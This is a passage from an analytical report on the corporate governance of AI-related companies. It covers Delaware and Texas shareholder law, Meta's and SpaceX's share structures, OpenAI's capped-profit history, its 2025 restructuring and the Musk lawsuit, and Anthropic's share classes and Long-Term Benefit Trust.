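The law also made it easier for directors to count as independent. If the board of a listed company has decided that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, courts presume that the director is independent, and shareholders need substantial and specific facts to show otherwise. The law also no longer treats someone with less than a third of the votes as a controller.

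The same law restricted shareholders' inspections of company records. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes this as a limit on "vexatious" demands. Shareholders can now generally get formal documents, such as board minutes and presentations, but not the emails and text messages in which a controller might have pressured a director.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026, in a case that shareholder Thomas Drew Rutledge brought over Clearway Energy's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court found that the legislature had not unlawfully taken power from the state's business court and could abolish claims that shareholders already had. The law also applies to past deals, unless a lawsuit was finished or pending by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq.

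Supporters of the change argue that Delaware's old rules encouraged lawsuits against reasonable deals and drove companies to other states. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) presents the ruling as part of an effort to protect Delaware's reputation with business. But a committee of directors is a weaker safeguard than a vote of outside shareholders when the controller decides whether those directors keep their seats. Outside shareholders could veto a bad deal under the old two-part test, but now a committee can approve it without their vote.

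### Meta's non-voting shares

Zuckerberg has revived the plan for non-voting shares that he gave up in 2017. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that every Meta shareholder would get one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg could sell his Class C shares to pay a wealth tax that California is considering.

If he eventually sold all of them, his share of the company would fall from about 13% to 7%, but he would keep his 60.6% of the votes. He would then bear 7 cents of each dollar the company wasted, instead of 13. In August he had asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, which would have let him sell 95% of his stake without losing any votes, but the directors negotiating with him called that "excessive".

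Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta could use the new shares to buy companies, hire AI researchers or raise cash without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Without nonvoting shares, a founder who fears losing control might refuse to issue stock even when the company needs money.

Two union funds and two individual investors sued on 27 October. They say that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three-member committee, partly by threatening to block any new voting shares. They also say that the committee's members weren't independent of him, and that one of them, Tony Xu, had given at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. The committee's independence is probably the most important dispute in the case, because Senate Bill 21 may protect the plan if the court accepts that the committee was independent.

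The plan takes effect on 19 January 2027. Meta wanted a full trial before then, but the court refused and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. A trial will follow in April, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

The shareholders have some reason for hope, because the same court recently blocked a restructuring that would have preserved the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet company. Cloudflare is seeking a review of the decision (Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). Google's shareholders did less well in a similar dispute, which left the founders in control. Google created its non-voting shares in 2014 after settling a lawsuit, and paid about $522 million in 2015 because the new shares traded below the voting ones.

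### Texas and compulsory arbitration

Richard Tornetta owned just nine Tesla shares, but he was able to challenge Musk's 2018 pay award, worth up to $56 billion, in court. A Delaware judge cancelled the award in 2024, though the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.

He couldn't have done so under SpaceX's rules. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX chose the maximum, which is about $53 billion of stock at the offering price. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but even a group of large pension funds might not reach the threshold. SpaceX acknowledged that the rule could face further challenges, although a federal court has already enforced a similar one at another Texas company.

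Among SpaceX's directors and executives, only Musk and Antonio Gracias have 3%. Gracias's investment firm, Valor, also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts that provide for about $20.2 billion in payments. So Gracias is one of the few people who could bring a derivative suit over these leases, but his own firm is the lessor.

Texas makes such cases harder to win, too. A shareholder must overcome a presumption that the directors acted properly, and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Delaware would require a controller with a conflict of interest to prove that the deal was fair, unless a safe harbour applied. A Texas company can also ask a court to confirm, before a deal goes ahead, that the directors reviewing it are independent. Anyone who later disputes the court's finding needs new facts.

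The third change came from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. For decades it had discouraged companies from going public if they required shareholders to resolve disputes through arbitration, a private process with no judge or jury. In September 2025 it announced that such a requirement would no longer affect whether it let an offering proceed. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) identifies SpaceX as the first major company to take advantage of the new policy.

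SpaceX's bylaws set out where a shareholder can sue:

1. Nearly every dispute, including one over securities fraud, goes to the Texas Business Court.
2. If another court makes a final ruling that it won't send the case there, the case goes to arbitration.
3. If a court makes a final ruling against arbitration too, the case goes to a federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts of Harris County.

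Under federal law, only federal courts can hear certain fraud claims. SpaceX thinks shareholders can waive this requirement, but admits that its position is untested.

The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of court. It applies wherever the case is heard, to the extent the law allows. Someone who lost $5,000 would have to sue alone, and SpaceX warned buyers that a case could cost more than they stood to recover. Delaware companies probably can't copy the arbitration clause, because a 2025 amendment requires them to let shareholders bring such claims in at least one court in the state.

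Fortune reported that public pension officials objected to these limits before the offering. SpaceX kept them, and investors bought the shares anyway.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can be generous to workers or the public if they can explain how this helps shareholders in the long run, but directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, don't have to justify such generosity that way.

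Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A board with $10 billion of profit could lawfully spend it on free medical research or pay it out as a dividend.

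Shareholders would find it very hard to overturn either choice. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal stake in it, and it isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Failing to strike a proper balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. That matters because Delaware lets a company exempt its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

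Directors with a conflict of interest lose this protection. A founder who made a public benefit corporation overpay his other company would face much the same claims as a founder who did this at any other Delaware company.

The public can't enforce the balance at all, because section 365 gives directors no duty to the people the company is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue, and section 367 restricts even them. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock. For the most valuable AI developers, that makes an enormous difference:

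| Company | Type of suit | Shares needed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta or Alphabet | Derivative | One, held since the alleged wrong | The price of one share |
| Anthropic | Over the balancing duty | $2 million of stock | $2 million |
| OpenAI, while private | Over the balancing duty | 2% | $25 billion |
| SpaceX | Derivative | 3% | $53 billion |

About 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough at the offering price. The OpenAI figure is based on its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion and would fall to $2 million on the day the company listed. Listing makes it much easier to bring such a case, but doesn't improve the chance of winning.

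The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served the public and the people it affects. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have it audited by an outsider unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Companies can drop public benefit status. xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was criticising OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

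### Musk on both sides

In March 2025, xAI bought the social network X with shares, valuing X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. SpaceX bought xAI just over ten months later. In its accounts, SpaceX treats both mergers as deals between "entities under common control", because Musk controlled all three companies. A merger normally needs the approval of each company's directors and shareholders. Musk held most of the shareholder votes and could replace the directors.

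None of the three was listed at the time, so there was no market price to check the terms against. In the merger of SpaceX and xAI, SpaceX was valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners 20% of the combined company. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company was worth $1.15 trillion and their stake $230 billion. They would then have received $80 billion more than xAI was worth, partly at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. Nobody can show that this happened, but an outside shareholder would have had to prove something like it to win damages.

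In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. The proposal received about 1.06 billion votes in favour, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. It failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. The vote was only advisory, though, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion, on what it described as the same terms as other investors.

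That investment became 19 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price. The gain makes a claim for damages harder, although it doesn't prove that the price was fair in January. Tesla has its own 3% rule, so shareholders would have needed roughly $40 billion of its stock to bring a derivative suit.

Tesla also does business with the companies it has invested in. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. In its prospectus, SpaceX states that its own, smaller purchases from Tesla were on terms at least as good as those available to outsiders, but it gives no such assurance about xAI's purchases. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk compete with the company and take business opportunities elsewhere, which is one of the main things a duty of loyalty would usually forbid.

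Some Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware in June 2024, alleging that Musk wronged Tesla by founding xAI as a rival and moving staff and resources to it. No court seems to have ruled on whether Musk treated outside shareholders fairly, either in that case or in any challenge to the two mergers.

Tesla and SpaceX may merge, which would be a far larger deal. In October, after Musk called a merger a "good idea", both companies disclosed that they had set up committees of directors to consider closer ties (Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). They had announced no terms by 8 November, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names the negotiators as Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson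 and Jack Hartung for Tesla, and Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX.

Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX but only about 20% of Tesla, so he would benefit from terms that favoured SpaceX. If they shifted $100 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose $20 billion on his Tesla shares and gain $46 billion on his SpaceX shares. Tesla's other shareholders would lose $80 billion.

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company, was a smaller version of the same conflict. Musk was the largest shareholder of both when Tesla paid about $2.6 billion for SolarCity in 2016. Shareholders sued, and a Delaware judge examined the evidence in a full trial under the entire fairness test. In 2022 he criticised Musk's involvement in the process but ruled against the shareholders because he found the price fair. The state's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2023.

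Tesla's shareholders may not get that far this time. Under Texas law they would have to meet the 3% threshold for a derivative suit and then prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing. They probably couldn't demand an appraisal either, since both companies are listed. Their best protection would be for Tesla's committee to refuse any deal unless the holders of a majority of the shares Musk doesn't own have approved it.

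## OpenAI: capped returns, a non-profit in control, and how both changed

A non-profit organisation controls OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI promised to limit its investors' returns and give any profit above the limit to that non-profit. It has since abolished the limit. The non-profit still appoints the directors, but events in 2023 cast doubt on how much power that gives it.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to this report's definition of transformative AI. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, but a charity has no shares to sell. In March 2019, OpenAI therefore created a for-profit partnership, which it called a "capped-profit"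 company (OpenAI, 2019).

The non-profit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and the non-profit would receive everything above it. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an investor's $10 million bought a claim on 1% of everything OpenAI paid out. If OpenAI paid out $50 billion, the investor would get $500 million. At $100 billion, they would get $1 billion and reach the cap. At $1 trillion, they would still get $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the other $9 billion would go to the non-profit.

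A cap of 100 times would hardly affect most investments, since reaching it within ten years takes a return of about 58% a year. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap mattered most in the rare outcomes in which a developer earns trillions, where it gave most of the money to the non-profit. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

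Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". A low cap makes a risky investment hard to justify. An investor who will either reach the cap or lose everything needs at least a 1% chance of success to break even with a cap of 100 times the investment, but about 17% with a cap of six times. The chance must be higher still to compensate the investor for waiting.

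The other terms also favoured the mission over investors:

- Investors and employees agreed that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.
- Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership.
- Only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on whether to pay investors at all.
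- OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing.

OpenAI's investment documents also warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Investors who signed these documents would struggle to argue later that OpenAI had misled them.

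The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The maximum return on a $10 million investment would rise from $1 billion to $6.2 billion after ten increases, and to $38 billion after twenty. Very few companies grow by 20% a year for that long, so the cap would probably have mattered less and less. The first investors had reason to want the change. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when they invested, its $300 billion valuation in early 2025 would already have brought them to the original cap, ignoring dilution.

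### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft would have commercial rights only to what OpenAI developed before AGI, and the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could also refuse to license any technology if licensing it would conflict with its mission.

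The clause was meant to prevent one company from controlling the most powerful technology, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to call a fairly capable system AGI, and Microsoft a financial reason to insist that no system yet qualified. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, the reported rate. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could stop paying $10 billion a year and offer its new models to Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft would lose those payments and its right to use the new models in its own products.

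The charter's definition couldn't settle such a dispute, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and how to measure whether AI does it better than humans. By late 2024, OpenAI was reportedly threatening to use the clause to get out of the contract.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through its different versions:

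| Agreement | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What would happen to Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | They would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | They would not cover AGI |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would confirm OpenAI's declaration | Some would end, but Microsoft could use models and products until 2032 |
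| April 2026 | It no longer matters | They end on fixed dates |

The $100 billion in the 2023 agreement was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under their caps. This protected Microsoft better than the charter's definition did, since OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until its systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full. But the systems only had to be capable of generating the profit, so the two companies could still have disagreed about the forecast.

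The panel, rather than OpenAI, would decide whether AGI had been reached, and the longer licence made that decision less consequential. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

Under the April 2026 amendment, as Microsoft (2026) described it, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total limit. These payments don't depend on "OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI can sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

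For the two companies this is probably an improvement, because a court can check a date or a sum of money far more easily than it can decide whether a machine outperforms humans. But OpenAI had also presented the clause as a way to keep AGI for everyone's benefit. The public wasn't a party to the contract, and the companies could drop the clause whenever both wanted to.

### The board fires Sam Altman

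The non-profit's board is a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them for the sake of a firm's stated mission. It used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from OpenAI the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

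Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the legal power to fire Altman. Investors had no votes and had signed documents putting the mission ahead of their money. But by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and owned the computers that ran it, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft and left the board in control of an organisation with few staff.

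Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chairman.

Employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. The employees' financial stake helped outside investors, who also wanted to preserve OpenAI's value but could not reverse the board's decision themselves. If the employees had backed the board, investors could have done little except refuse to provide more money.

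Despite the board's defeat, a mission guardian might still prevail in other circumstances. The directors barely explained their decision, even to staff, and had no successor ready whom employees would accept. A better prepared board might have kept enough people to carry on. The employees' threat to leave also worked because OpenAI couldn't develop its models without them. If AI did most of the research, far fewer people could threaten the company by leaving, and formal control over its computers and models would matter more.

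### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI needed much more money after 2023, and new investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. Those who invested in October 2024 could reportedly demand their money back with interest if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

OpenAI first proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, opposed this. OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 to leave the non-profit in control, and both officials agreed not to object. When the new plan took effect on 28 October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group PBC and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

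| | Gave up | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Its claim on all profit above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and possibly more later |
| Microsoft | Its first claim on profits up to its cap, and its right of first refusal to supply computing power | About 27% of the shares, a longer licence and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services |
| Employees and other investors | Their first claim on profits up to their caps | About 47% of the shares |

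*OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* notes that investors' returns are now unlimited. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The share price would have to grow by almost 17% a year, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion.

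### Was the charity paid enough?

The answer depends mainly on how much OpenAI would ever earn. In 2024 the financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that investors' capped claims came to at most about $272 billion. Suppose they were $300 billion, that investors would have received everything up to that amount, and that the Foundation keeps its 26%:

| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Non-profit's part under the old terms | Foundation's part under the new terms |
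|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI becomes a fairly successful technology company, but much worse off if it earns trillions. Critics therefore see the restructuring as a transfer of wealth from the Foundation to investors. OpenAI existed to build AGI, and most of the value of the Foundation's earlier claim came from the chance that it would succeed. The extra shares would restore some of that value, but only if the share price rises enough.

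Defenders of the restructuring can reply that a claim on everything above the caps is worth little if the caps keep OpenAI from raising enough money to compete. In the $10 trillion case, the new terms leave the Foundation with about 27% of what it would have had. If only that outcome mattered, the Foundation would come out ahead if the restructuring made it more than about 3.7 times as likely. An increase from 2% to 8% would be enough, but one from 20% to 30% would not.

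The rising caps also weaken the critics' case. If every cap had grown by 20% a year, $300 billion of claims would have become about $1.9 trillion after ten increases, and the non-profit would have done better under the old terms only if OpenAI paid out more than about $2.5 trillion. The Foundation can also sell some of its 26% stake now to pay for charitable work, whereas few people would have bought a claim on profits above a cap that OpenAI might never reach.

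Investors' demand for a refund right suggests that the caps were an obstacle to raising money. But investors will ask for better terms whenever they think they can get them, so the demand doesn't show that OpenAI had to give up as much as it did. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California agreed not to object, relying on information from OpenAI that included its assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the non-profit.

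The final plan was clearly better for the non-profit than the first one, and it left the non-profit in control. Buyers often pay 20% to 40% extra for control of a company, so OpenAI's original proposal had raised the question of whether the non-profit would get enough for giving it up. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, acknowledges that the attorneys general also made OpenAI write the non-profit's mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

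### What the Foundation still controls

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI's directors as long as it holds these shares. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't make that power exclusive. If other shareholders could also remove a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

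OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create most kinds of new shares that can vote on the election of directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

A shareholder who hopes that a larger company will buy OpenAI therefore needs the Foundation to agree, however high the bid.

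On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas ordinary public benefit corporation law requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards. If directors delayed a release for safety reasons and the delay cost $10 billion in sales, shareholders would have no claim against them, because the directors could not legally have considered the loss.

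These powers matter only if the Foundation is willing to use them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the boards of the Foundation and the company had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect. Someone who approved a decision as a director of the company is unlikely to overrule it as a director of the Foundation.

The attorneys general only partly addressed this. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be off the company's board within a year. One is the chair of the safety committee, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the training seems unlikely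 to make much difference in a serious dispute.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and sought as much as $134 billion. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken it over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk also stood to gain if the lawsuit held OpenAI back, because he controlled xAI, a competitor.

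OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the donations weren't specific enough to create a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for a particular charitable purpose. It also argued that the non-profit had benefited greatly from the business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly mentioned the non-profit's stake, by then worth roughly $200 billion.

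On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not rule on the merits of his claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

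Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). His chances don't look good, because appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when he learned of the plans. The judge also said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

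The verdict removed a large risk for OpenAI's shareholders without establishing that OpenAI had treated the charity lawfully. It also shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. A plaintiff who sues after the first small change may have little harm to prove, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting for a big one.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its shares

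OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so it doesn't have to publish its prospectus until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. Investors therefore know much less about its share classes than about Anthropic's or SpaceX's. OpenAI hasn't said what voting rights, if any, the shares it sells to the public will have.

*OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware approved on the day of the restructuring, allows the company to issue up to about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares. The California memorandum requires the Foundation's approval to issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, but makes an exception for Class B common stock issued in acquisitions. This suggests that Class B holders have some say over directors, although only the Foundation can appoint directors.

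The Foundation's share of the company has probably already fallen. The company was valued at $852 billion at the time of the June filing, so if the Foundation's stake was worth $200 billion, it owned about 23%. This doesn't weaken the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors depends on its Class N stock, not on how much of the company it owns.

In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Ma that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that he was happy to do the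 necessary safety work as a private company.

OpenAI still depends on large private investors. In early December, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported that their doubts about the price were making its latest round hard to close. The 2024 investors used their bargaining power to help remove the caps, and new ones could ask for other protections, such as a right to information or to a share of future profits.

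### Who can enforce what

OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft is the easiest of its promises to enforce. OpenAI owes Microsoft a percentage of its revenue whether or not it makes a profit, and Microsoft can sue if a payment is late. As a shareholder, however, Microsoft has to wait for a dividend like any other shareholder.

The attorneys general can enforce the promises about the mission. Disputes over California's memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum unless the state consents. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The state can use that time to investigate, partly at the Foundation's expense, but it can't veto the change and would have to persuade a court to stop it. Both attorneys general are elected, and their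 successors may be less interested in OpenAI.

OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) set out what the first report, then due soon, should contain. Members of the public can read the reports but, as with any public benefit corporation, can't sue if the company neglects its mission. They also can't recover the above-cap profits that OpenAI once promised to use for their benefit, because the attorneys general have agreed to the exchange.

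No comparable official protects shareholders. They have only the same limited rights to sue as shareholders of any Delaware public benefit corporation, and they can't appoint any directors.

The other shareholders' interests do overlap with the Foundation's. The Foundation receives about a quarter of every dividend and, as a charity, needs cash to give away, so it may want OpenAI to start paying dividends sooner than a founder would. But it can also benefit without dividends, because the California memorandum requires OpenAI to give it free access to the staff, technology and other resources that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. If OpenAI provided $1 billion of computing and staff time, a Foundation with 26% of the shares would bear $260 million of the cost and the other shareholders the remaining $740 million.

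## Anthropic: a trust and the founders hold the votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, guards the company's mission and chooses most of its directors. The trust shares control with Anthropic's founders, who can outvote all other shareholders combined. People who bought shares in the November 2026 offering have the same claim on dividends as the founders.

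### Five classes of stock

On the cover of its October registration statement, Anthropic described its "novel capital and corporate governance structure", which has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
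| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | A company that belongs to seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General votes cover matters put to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger or a shareholder proposal. Shareholders also use them to fill the board seats that the trust doesn't control.

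Class N stock usually turns into Class A when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would gain votes and each existing Class A share would have a smaller portion of the vote, but the founders would still have 50.1%.

According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares amount to about 5% of the company and were worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price. The fund has the same claim as any other shareholder from the first dividend, whereas under the Windfall Clause shareholders would give up money only if profits became enormous.

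### The trust

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Zinner, one of these appointments needs additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust chose one of five directors and would gain a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

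The trust has been slow to use that right. Jay Kreps left the board in May, and the trust still hadn't filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the LessWrong user loops (2026). During those months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust had no working majority. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

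At the time of the listing, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

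*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the registration statement that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but their real power is to choose and remove directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, which it would have to do through those directors. Under the pre-listing charter, the trust also received advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so it would have had time to replace directors who supported the transfer.

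### The founders' share

The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company was preparing them, partly to protect the founders against pressure from outside shareholders.

The Class F share belongs to a company with seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Any four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

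Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, their shares make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic and were worth almost $140 billion at the offer price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. After that, the founders will own about 2% of the company but still have 50.1% of the general votes. If Anthropic then wasted $1 billion, the founders would lose about $20 million and the other shareholders $980 million.

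That gap between economic stake and voting power is wider than Musk's at SpaceX or Zuckerberg's at Meta. But Musk and Zuckerberg can each choose their whole board, while Anthropic's founders can choose only three of seven directors.

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes of their Class F share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three to three over a proposal, and 70% of Class A votes support it. Then 70% of the Class F votes also go in favour, and the proposal passes with 70% overall. While the founders' share exists, outside shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked in this way.

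The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days, so at least five have to leave first. If only three remain, two of them can presumably control the share.

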